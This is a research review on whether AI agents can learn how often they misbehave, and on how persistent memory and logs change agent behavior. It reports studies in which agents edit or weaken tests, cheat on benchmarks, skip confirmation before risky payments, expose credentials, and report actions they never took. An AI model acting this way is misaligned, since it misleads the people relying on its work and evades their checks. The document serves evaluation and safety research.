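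A record can also reinforce the behavior it contains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on long tasks after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers showed this effect by inserting errors into histories, without an environment in which the errors had consequences. Whether a record reinforces a behavior or reduces it may depend on whether the context marks the behavior as a fault or merely presents it as an example to continue.

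Suppose a coding agent edits failing tests in 4% of jobs when it has no record, and that telling it a rate of *r*% changes its actual rate to 4 − *r*/2 percent. An agent told "4%" edits tests in 2% of jobs. If the developer keeps updating the record to match, the rate rises to 3%, falls to 2.5%, and eventually settles near 2.7%, the only figure that remains true after the agent reads it. With a stronger reaction, such as 4 − *r* percent, the rate would alternate between 0% and 4%.

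If real agents respond this way, a rate measured in fresh instances will not hold for agents that carry a record. Assessors could repeat the measurement with the record in the context, but an agent whose record keeps growing would have no single rate to measure.

### Evidence that models have some access to themselves

Earlier studies found more self-knowledge in models. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* recounts, Felix Binder and colleagues showed in 2024 that a finetuned model could predict its own behavior better than a different model with the same information. They noted that the model might do this by simulating its own forward pass. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published work on models that could describe their own insecure code. In both cases, the models had this self-knowledge without a behavioral record in the context.

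A more direct approach is to alter a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called *concept injection*. He recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. After telling the model that someone might inject a thought, he added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

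When Lindsey injected a concept into their activations at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. They sometimes did so at the start of the reply, before the injection had affected any text they could have inferred it from. In another experiment, Lindsey placed the unrelated word "bread" in the model's reply and asked about it, and the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intended. He describes these abilities as highly unreliable.

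Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness excludes what an agent learns by reading its logs. A model's report about its own state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state through an internal connection. A report that the model could have inferred from its earlier outputs does not count. An agent that checks its logs to count how often it edited tests fails this condition, but the count may give it better information about its tendency to edit tests than introspection could.

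*Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) disputes the interpretation of the injection experiments. In those experiments, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer may show only that the model noticed something odd. The paper adds trials in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept and the researchers don't alter the activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on these trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, so the results are a reason to doubt his interpretation but not a failed replication.

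The same paper reexamines experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that were based on their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models may not have used their internal states. When the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common label.

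The best evidence from ordinary questions comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It guessed once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

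(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, an increase in accuracy from 70% to 80% with the explanation is one third of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on this measure. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to the reasoning it wrote before answering. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning first, also had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest of the five.

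Another capable model's explanation could provide most of the benefit of a model's own explanation. Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

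### Predicting one answer and predicting a rate

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different things. Lindsey asked about a state in the current forward pass, Mayne and colleagues asked about single answers to nearby questions, and Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. In Blandfort and Pawar's view, no single forward pass represents such a rate.

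Their finetuning experiments give the clearest support for separating the two. They trained models, as Binder did, to predict a property of their next response to a single prompt, then asked the same models to predict their own rates across conditions.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after training | Correlation for self-reported rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
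| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four models became much better at predicting single responses, but their knowledge of how often they behave in a given way hardly changed. A positive result like Binder's can therefore be genuine without showing that the model knows these rates.

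An intermediate quantity is the rate *p(x)* on one fixed prompt, which Zeng and colleagues include in their August 2026 benchmark along with predictions of single answers. In an example chosen to illustrate failure, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming exercise would call one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of five sampled solutions did. If the estimate had been right, a result that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five solutions. The model had mentioned the alternative method in its reasoning but assumed that it would rarely use it.

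Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models predict their own behavior better than other models do. After training to estimate how likely a prompt change is to alter an answer, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model predicted its own. Self-prediction did have an advantage in another pairing, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success in predicting a model's behavior depends at least as much on general ability as on being that model.

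This distinction does not fully resolve the conflict. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact items, they asked about one item at a time and averaged the answers over 20 items per condition. Even though the models only had to predict single cases, asking them about themselves had no clear advantage over asking them about AI agents in general. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for single answers, but their models were explaining answers they had already given rather than predicting them. Both results are also compatible with a real advantage that is too small to matter in most uses.

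One of Blandfort and Pawar's side experiments suggests how both could be true. They showed models the exact exam questions and asked them to predict how another named model would do. In the data used for tuning the methods, the predictions fit the predictor's own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading an exam question apparently makes a model work on it, and the result affects its prediction for any model. A model could then have some privileged information about a single case but be unable to separate it from its beliefs about other models. This is tentative, because a related self-prediction advantage on the same evaluation did not recur in the final test data.

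Even without a record, models do seem to know some of their tendencies that extend across contexts. The models that described their code as insecure were reporting a general habit. In the experiment where models made choices in one context window and reported the priorities behind them in another, the reports were accurate, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In both cases, researchers had recently trained the tendency into the model. Such training may make a behavior so consistent that a model can recognize it by imagining one case, or it may store a description along with the habit. Neither mechanism would help a model recognize a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

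Blandfort and Pawar propose a test that could show where models have difficulty. A researcher would show a model all the items in a condition at once, ask for the overall rate, and compare that estimate with the average of the model's answers about each item. Both methods give the model the same information, so if models do worse when estimating the overall rate directly, their weakness lies in combining many uncertain cases. An agent with a complete log would not have that weakness, because its scaffold could count the cases with a short program.

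## Memory that carries over between sessions

The memory systems in current products store what seems likely to help with later work, mostly facts about the user and the project, which is much less than a complete log of an agent's runs. Experiments from 2026 show that even these notes can greatly change an agent's behavior, so an agent with memory may act differently from the one that assessors tested. There is no comparable evidence that agents learn their own tendencies from such notes.

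### How a note reaches a later session

Persistent memory involves four steps. Something triggers a write, the system stores some text, a later session retrieves part of it, and that part enters the new context.

Claude Code, a coding agent, begins every session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent writes a note when it judges that something would be useful in a future conversation, or when the user asks it to remember something. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections and approvals, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. The agent skips anything it could work out from the code. Each note has its own text file, and an index file lists them all. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the other files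 when it needs them. The software deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so the notes may eventually be the only record of a session on that machine.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more general version for developers who build their own agents on Claude. The model requests operations such as viewing, creating or editing a file, and the developer's application carries them out on storage it controls. Enabling the tool adds a standing instruction for the model to check memory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. The application returns a file's text as a tool result, so the text enters the context like any other tool's output.

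Memories can also be written outside a conversation. Since April 2025, OpenAI has used a background process called *dreaming* to go through a user's ChatGPT history and select memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announces a newer version that aims to keep them fresh and correct. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product keeps a broad, continually updated summary, while an older option keeps a list of separate items. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also turn earlier sessions into local files. It skips short sessions and removes secrets, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

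These systems differ in how much an outside assessor can see. Anyone with access to the machine can read Claude Code's notes. ChatGPT's summary may omit details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply, so an assessor can't fully reconstruct what the model read.

### What a test with empty memory measures

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give a compact notation for this process. Suppose an agent with memory design *a* has already had ℓ interactions. For a new input *x*, its memory returns the text *r*ₐ(*x*, ℓ), and the model draws its response *y* from a distribution that depends on both:

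*y* ~ π(· | *x*, *r*ₐ(*x*, ℓ)).

The baseline, *NullMemory*, returns nothing for any input *x* or history, so the response comes from π(· | *x*, ∅), where π is the underlying model. Running the same input through the same weights with and without memory isolates the effect of memory.

Memory can affect assessors' position in two ways. The agent may learn about itself from retrieved text that describes its past behavior, which would weaken single-context blindness. The retrieved text may also change what the agent does. Assessors who use fresh instances measure how often a behavior occurs under π(· | *x*, ∅), whereas users interact with π(· | *x*, *r*ₐ(*x*, ℓ)). This mismatch can arise even if the agent learns nothing about itself. For example, a note that the user dislikes questions contains no information about the agent's dispositions, but it could make the agent ask fewer questions.

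### Notes from harmless work

In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues measured this kind of change in five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, an agent first completed a scripted session in which the user neither requested nor rewarded harmful behavior, then wrote a note about the session. The researchers loaded either the note or the raw transcript into a fresh session with a task outside the agent's proper scope, and compared the agent's behavior with how it handled the same task without memory.

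In one set of experiments, the user asked for a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told the agent not to check first. The later tasks had much higher stakes, and an agent that looked into them would find a reason to ask the user before acting. In one, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, the agent held back in all ten runs. With a note in memory that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation", it applied the settings in all ten. In both conditions, its instructions called for care with irreversible actions.

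Although the notes came only from coding chores, they increased unsafe actions about as much in everyday matters such as housing and immigration as in coding. They also made agents skip optional safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone. A user saying "you should prioritize speed here" had a similar, usually smaller, effect.

Liang and colleagues describe two ways an agent can overgeneralize from a past session. When it writes a memory note, it can word the note so broadly that it covers situations where the original session doesn't justify the behavior. When it later reads the note, it can also apply it to situations the wording doesn't cover. Suppose that acting without asking is right only for deleting scratch files, and that 90% of later tasks are other kinds of work. An agent that exactly follows the note "don't ask before deleting scratch files" does no harm, but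 one that exactly follows "don't ask" acts wrongly in 90% of tasks.

Both kinds of overgeneralization occurred. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But even notes with fairly narrow wording led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Raw transcripts preserve the original circumstances exactly, yet they raised the rate of unsafe actions in everyday tasks from under 1% to 34% for Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for Opus 4.7. An assessor therefore can't tell how an agent will use a memory just by reading the memory.

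A small number of such notes could make an empty-memory test misleading. Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 0.6% of everyday tasks without memory and 58% with notes. If 2% of users had such a note and all users brought similar tasks, the overall rate would be about 1.8%, three times the rate in the test, and roughly two thirds of the unsafe actions would occur with the users who had the note.

### Weakened tests and cheating

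In another set of experiments, agents learned a legitimate way to repair tests. The program was correct and the agent couldn't edit it, but the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right fix. Each agent did ten such repairs in separate sessions and kept a note as it went.

Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 cases. The test was correct, but the program contained a broken safeguard that the agent could not edit, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. They counted the agent as *masking* the fault if the final test no longer detected it. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown role. Agents without memory masked this fault in none of 15 attempts, while agents with notes masked it in 33 of 60. Across all cases, 79% of the tests that masked a fault made the same call as before but now expected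 the faulty output. Such a test would fail if someone later fixed the safeguard.

They also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table gives rates without memory and with the agents' own notes.

| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday tasks | Masked safeguard faults | Cheating on ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
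| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% → 79% | 11% → 78% | up 4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% | up 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% → 58% | 12% → 77% | up 19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% → 16% | 5% → 41% | 29% → 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 18% → 19% |

Without memory, the Sonnet and Opus models all cheated on ImpossibleBench at rates between 28% and 30%, so testing them only with empty memory would have made them seem equally trustworthy. But notes in memory raised their rates by 4 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. The order of susceptibility also varied by task, as Opus 4.8 was the least affected of these models on everyday tasks and the most affected on ImpossibleBench.

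Fable 5's results look reassuring partly because of how Liang and colleagues counted unfinished runs. They counted runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34% with memory, and Opus 4.8's rose from 60% to 95%. Memory also changed how many runs finished, so these figures aren't a clean comparison either. In the masking experiment, a safety classifier stopped 39% of Fable 5's sessions with notes, and these counted as not masking.

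GPT-5.6 went from masking 36% of faults to masking 96%, even though it was more careful about scope when writing notes, at least in the confirmation experiments. In those experiments, 15% of its notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. It left nearly all its ImpossibleBench runs unfinished, so its cheating rates there are uninformative.

The form of the memory mattered as much as the sessions it recorded. Sonnet 5 masked 82% of faults when given its own notes, but only 0.8% when given transcripts of the same sessions, compared with 3% without memory. A developer who tests an agent like this with transcripts in the context would learn little about how it behaves with notes.

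Notes can also make the same model more sycophantic with some users and too critical with others, so a single sycophancy rate would not describe either group's experience. When the notes came from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. When they came from users who had complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

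Liang and colleagues designed these situations to provoke failures, so the figures show how large the effect can be, not how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also loaded one short memory file automatically, whereas deployed agents often choose among many notes. When they had Sonnet 4.6 write its notes in a file that already held about 2,300 characters of unrelated facts about the user, its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, mainly because it wrote fewer standing rules. The rules it did write were about as harmful as before.

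### What happens as memory accumulates

Liang and colleagues tested agents after one to fifteen sessions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied much longer histories and asked whether the risk grows over time. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory because the emails themselves had become more sensitive, so counting failures over time could not by itself answer the question.

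They therefore kept the test inputs fixed and varied only the memory. They replayed the first ℓ interactions, froze the resulting memory, and ran the same 40 inputs against it without saving anything from the test. They repeated this every 200 interactions. A failure counted as *memory-induced* if a judge model found the response unsafe, the response to the same input without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to the retrieved text.

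Besides the Enron emails, the data included two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. The researchers compared eight memory designs. The memory-induced violation rate rose most for designs that search widely through old material, reaching about 30% to 50% in the synthetic offices. It stayed fairly flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a short-term design that favors recent material. Shuffling the interactions weakened the increase for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

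In the medical practice, this can happen without an attacker or an obvious mistake. An assistant stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's details because they are relevant to the question. The number of such matches grows as the assistant handles more patients.

One of the two sets of test inputs contained only inputs that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. Randomly chosen inputs gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The measure also counts only cases where memory made a safe response unsafe, so it would miss any failures that memory prevented. A separate comparison did find more violations overall with memory than without.

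Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work inside a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. They ran 20 routine developer tasks on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. In each task, the memory contained a workflow that the agent had written down earlier and that would expose passwords or other credentials if followed uncritically. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer interactions. Violations increased with the amount of this material in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, so the platform seems to matter as well as the model, although the difference is only about four of the 20 tasks.

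They suggest that a longer memory dilutes the agent's attention to safety instructions, and that routine mentions of configuration files make access to credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same added text both lengthened the memory and mentioned configuration files. No agent flagged the unsafe behavior in any of the combinations, even though the dangerous workflow was in its own notes.

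Restoring an agent's original instructions may not undo what its memory has changed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favored quick, decisive answers. The agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories in place. A judge model rated how strongly the agent's responses showed the decisive style, giving 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about 68% of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and is just an illustration, but it suggests that checking a deployed agent's weights and instructions against the tested version isn't enough.

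### Safety arguments about a single episode

In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues conclude that once stored information can authorize future behavior, "the single-episode safety argument no longer holds". That argument depends on a clean prompt and authorized tool calls, and they point out that stored information can undermine both. Filtering the current prompt doesn't prevent a saved credential from working after the user meant it to expire, or an old summary from overriding new evidence because it matches the query more strongly.

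In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) similarly argue that tests of a system at one moment miss risks that build up across sessions. They say a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, should include measurements over time. Their article is a perspective piece and reports no new experiments.

The survey's claim is too strong if taken literally. In the notation above, memory can affect the response only through the retrieved text, which is part of the context. An argument that covered every context an agent might encounter would therefore also cover an agent with memory. In practice, however, assessors can test only a small share of those contexts, and a memory that appears free of malicious content may still be harmful. Every note in Liang and colleagues' experiments came from benign work, so a filter for malicious content would have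 found nothing to remove.

Some single-episode arguments still hold because they rely on limits outside the model. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's memory as context rather than enforced configuration, and recommends a *hook* for anything that must not happen. A hook is a program that runs before a tool call and can block it whatever the model decides. If a hook blocks payments to unverified accounts, it will still block them when the model has a note about skipping confirmation. Some permissions are themselves stored information, like the saved credential in Ding and colleagues' example, so this protection depends on keeping them up to date.

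The claim holds much better for arguments that rest on a model's measured dispositions. An empty-memory test could still be a good approximation for a system that memory barely affects, but assessors would have to test with memory to identify those systems. Liang and colleagues recommend that such tests include tasks outside the scope of what the agent remembers. Assessors can't reproduce every user's notes, so some checking may have to happen during use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the input and the retrieved text before the model responds. It caught 97% and 98% of memory-induced violations in the two synthetic offices, though around half of its warnings were false alarms.

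### Whether agents learn their own rates from memory

No published study appears to show an agent using persistent memory to learn how often it behaves in a given way. Liang et al. and Al-Tawaha et al. measured what agents did with memories, but didn't ask them to estimate how often they behaved in a given way. Blandfort and Pawar asked for such estimates, but from histories the researchers had compiled.

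Current products are also poorly suited to helping agents observe their own behavior. Claude Code's notes on the user's corrections come closest to a behavioral record. Suppose the agent edited failing tests in 12 of 400 sessions, and the user noticed and objected three times. The memory might contain the three corrections, but not the nine edits the user missed or the total number of sessions, so the agent could not work out that it edits failing tests in 3% of sessions.

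An agent could keep better records of its actions. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.7 wrote in a note that it had deleted a migration file in session 1. If an agent added one line like this per session to Claude Code's index, the part that loads automatically would cover at most 200 sessions, too few to reliably reveal a 1-in-1,000 behavior.

An agent could use Anthropic's memory tool to keep a one-line running tally, such as "edited tests in 12 of 400 sessions". But it would have to recognize the behavior each time, count the sessions where the behavior didn't occur, and update the total without errors. Scaffolds that analyze whole trajectories could do this more reliably, because they don't depend on what the agent chose to write down.

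Even an accurate tally would combine sessions in which the agent had different memories. Its early sessions came before most of its notes existed, and Liang and colleagues found that a single session's note can sharply change behavior. One test-repair session raised Sonnet 4.6's masking rate from 11% to 52%. An agent that averaged its record from before and after that session would get a figure wrong for both periods.

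## Agents that reread their past runs

A scaffold can keep an agent's trajectories and analyze them instead of relying on what the agent chose to write down. A complete set of trajectories would let someone count how often the agent edits failing tests. But systems that learn from trajectories mostly extract advice about tasks and usually don't preserve these counts.

### From a log to a lesson

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again. In March 2026, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, extended the idea to successful runs and to new tasks. Their system works in five steps:

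1. The scaffold logs the run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results.
2. The system judges the outcome. It uses a report from a test harness if there is one, and otherwise infers the outcome from the agent's own remarks, such as a comment that it has noticed an error.
3. A language model traces the cause backward through the log, because a failure at step 15 may come from an assumption the agent made at step 3.
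4. The system writes a lesson. A clean success produces a strategy tip, a recovery from an error produces a recovery tip, and a slow success produces an optimization tip. For example, an agent that emptied a shopping cart one item at a time gets a tip about the command that empties it at once.
5. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves relevant tips and puts them in the prompt.

Before storing the tips, the system removes names and merges overlapping tips, so ten failures with the same cause may become one tip. Each stored tip keeps the identifiers of the runs it came from, so a developer can trace it back to them. The agent sees only the advice, the steps to follow and the situation in which they apply.

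Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as shopping and email. On tasks that had not contributed any tips, the tips raised its completion rate from 69.6% to 73.2%. The share of scenarios in which it completed every variant of a task, usually three, rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, so the tips mainly made the agent more consistent. Among the hardest scenarios this share rose from 19.1% to 47.6%, but that is an increase from 4 to 10 of only 21 scenarios. Poor retrieval could cancel the benefit, and the agent did slightly worse than with no memory when the system took tips from only the three most similar past tasks.

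Most such tips are about the task, such as a reminder to check for a payment method before starting checkout. Some could be about the test, because when a harness report is available, the system works out what each check validates, and a tip based on this could help later runs satisfy the grader. The causal analysis comes closest to describing how the agent tends to behave, since it may find that the agent assumed something without checking. But the system turns this finding into an instruction to check, which doesn't tell the agent how often it makes such assumptions.

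### Switching experience on and off

An agent with memory may improve for reasons unrelated to its memory, such as easier tasks. To isolate the effect of memory, *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related tasks, each in a fresh session, and ran the later tasks both with and without access to what earlier sessions saved. The 26 scenarios cover remembering facts, reusing workflows, looking up stored information and replacing outdated information.

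All seven models improved with memory when they ran in a scaffold called Hermes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4. The gains were smaller, between 0.03 and 0.19, for reusing a workflow, which is the part most like learning from past runs. In another scaffold, Agent-Zero, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.08 lower with memory.

In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience through practice. One agent sets practice tasks, a second attempts them and updates a memory, and a third checks the results without seeing the second agent's reasoning or memory. The system then freezes the memory and uses it for the real task. With this memory instead of an empty one, the system fully completed 35 of 82 tasks rather than 31 on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, and 34 of 67 rather than 33 on Agents' Last Exam. The first agent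 chose the practice tasks with the target task in view, so these gains may not carry over to tasks the system hasn't prepared for.

On four tasks, agents that first explored widely and then practiced hard cases scored 74.5% on average, compared with 65.5% for agents that only explored widely and 56.5% for agents that only practiced hard cases. On two of the four tasks, agents that only practiced hard cases did worse than agents with an empty memory.

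These experiments show that stored experience can improve an agent's performance. None of them tested whether the agents learned how often they misbehave, which an agent doesn't need to know to perform better.

### Four failures in 200 runs

Suppose a log contains all of a coding agent's last 200 runs, and the agent edited a failing test in 4 of them. The estimated rate is 4/200, or 2%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

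[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 200, it runs from about 0.8% to 5%.

Now suppose the scaffold keeps only a lesson from each of the four failures and deletes the log. The agent can learn from the lessons that it sometimes edits tests, and perhaps what leads it to do so. But it can't work out how often it does this, because it no longer has the total number of runs. An agent that edits tests often and one that rarely does could both have the same four lessons.

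| Total runs behind the four lessons | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% to 0.26% |
| Unknown | None | None |

If the system has also merged the four lessons into one, the agent has lost the number of runs that produced the lesson too. The scaffold could keep both that number and the total by adding "4 of 200 runs" to the lesson.

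A log that includes both failures and clean runs can still give the wrong failure rate if the scaffold selects which runs to keep. Suppose it keeps every failure but only one in ten clean runs, to save space. If the log then contains 4 failures and about 20 clean runs, the failure rate appears to be 17%. Anyone who knows the selection rule can correct this by counting each clean run ten times, but an agent that sees only the log cannot. Zhu and colleagues' practice runs would have a similar bias, because the agent that sets the tasks looks for weaknesses in the memory.

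Labeling mistakes matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose a judge model catches 80% of the edited tests and wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. In the 200 runs, it would flag about three real edits and four clean runs. The measured rate would be 3.5%, and more than half of the flagged runs would be clean. Developers can correct for this if they have measured the judge's error rates on runs that people have checked.

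Agents are poor judges of their own runs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent reviewing finished runs estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% had succeeded. This is a problem for systems like Fang and colleagues', which rely on the agent's own remarks when they have no test report. A log should record tool calls as well as the agent's remarks, because agents can report actions they never took. In Joo and Kim's *Narrow and Deep* (2026), agents adjusted the settings of a working air-handling plant, and in at least 4 of 14 runs they reported changes they had never made. In one run, an agent reported five changes over more than three hours without issuing any commands.

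Even an accurate log reflects the particular mix of tasks the agent was given. Suppose, as before, that the agent edits tests in 1 in 10 jobs with no honest solution and 1 in 1,000 routine ones. If about 19% of its jobs had no honest solution, it would edit tests in 2% of jobs overall. If that share rose to half, the overall rate would be about 5%, even though the agent hadn't changed.

A change of model version causes a similar problem. If the developer updated the model after run 100 and all four edits came earlier, the rate was 4% before the update, and the 2% average describes neither version. The log also doesn't establish that the update helped. If the rate had stayed the same, all four edits would still fall in the first half about 1 time in 16, and 100 runs without an edit are compatible with a rate as high as 3%. A scaffold therefore has to store the date, task type and model version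 with each run. It should also record which lessons were in the prompt, since these can change behavior.

### Records that agents leave unread

An accurate record helps an agent only if the agent reads it. Joo and Kim's October 2026 study tested whether agents do this, using four open-weight models with between 9 billion and about 750 billion parameters. The models diagnosed real incidents at a plant and could search its operating journal, which recorded past incidents, including the one under diagnosis. They called the search tool in only 4 of 80 trials, and two of the models never called it. The journal described the plant and not the agents' own runs, but an agent with a searchable log of its runs also has to choose whether to search it.

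Joo and Kim then gave the agents the same lesson in different ways. In the two tasks where the plant's standard briefing already contained the lesson, removing it from the prompt lowered scores from 0.89 to 0.64 and from 1.02 to 0.86 (bonus points allowed scores above 1). The agents could still search for the journal entry that contained the lesson. When Joo and Kim put that entry in the prompt, the scores rose to 0.92 and 1.02. So the agents could use the record, but they seldom looked for it. In the trials where the lesson was only in the journal, only the largest model's searches found the decisive sentence.

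Xue and colleagues observed the same problem in PAST-Bench, where agents often drafted a plan without first consulting what they had saved. They tried preventing the agent from answering until it had read the relevant records. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the benefit of memory on tasks that depended on stored information from 0.09 to 0.17, but lowered the average score with memory across all kinds of task from 0.66 to 0.55.

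Agents don't always act on a record in their context. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system retrieved the correct value in 55 episodes on hard tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave agents a ledger of their completed steps. In 44 of the 46 cases where they repeated a step, the ledger in their context had already marked it as done. With another memory design that returned past exchanges word for word, the agents never repeated a step when their original confirmation of it was in their context.

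*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) similarly found that agents relied on raw trajectories but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons, partly because the lessons were not specific enough. This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' experiments, in which notes from past sessions sometimes changed behavior far more than transcripts did. That may be because the notes often contained simple standing rules, which are easier to apply than vague lessons.

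Models also differ in how they respond to a record of their failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models fail at tasks within one context and then decide whether to attempt more. Some became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not. An agent that reads about its 4 failures in 200 runs may not change its behavior.

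### Deciding whose behavior a log describes

Before an agent draws conclusions about itself from a log, it has to judge that the log describes its own model's behavior (self-attribution). If the scaffold has labeled the log, for instance, the agent can do this without *self-recognition*, the ability to tell from a text alone that one's own model wrote it. Five kinds of log raise different difficulties.

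If a log is reliably labeled as the agent's own, the agent only has to believe the label. It might still judge its own behavior too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the risk of insecure code. Telling the models who had written the code typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Models were more lenient when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a fresh context, especially if they really had written it. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch containing a vulnerability that an attacker's instructions had led it to write. An agent that counts failures in its log should therefore do so in a new session, with the log presented as material to review.

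If a log doesn't label who wrote each entry, the agent has to recognize its own output, and the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. As Lindsey recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that finetuning could make them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent ability. The models they tested instead chose the answer they thought best.

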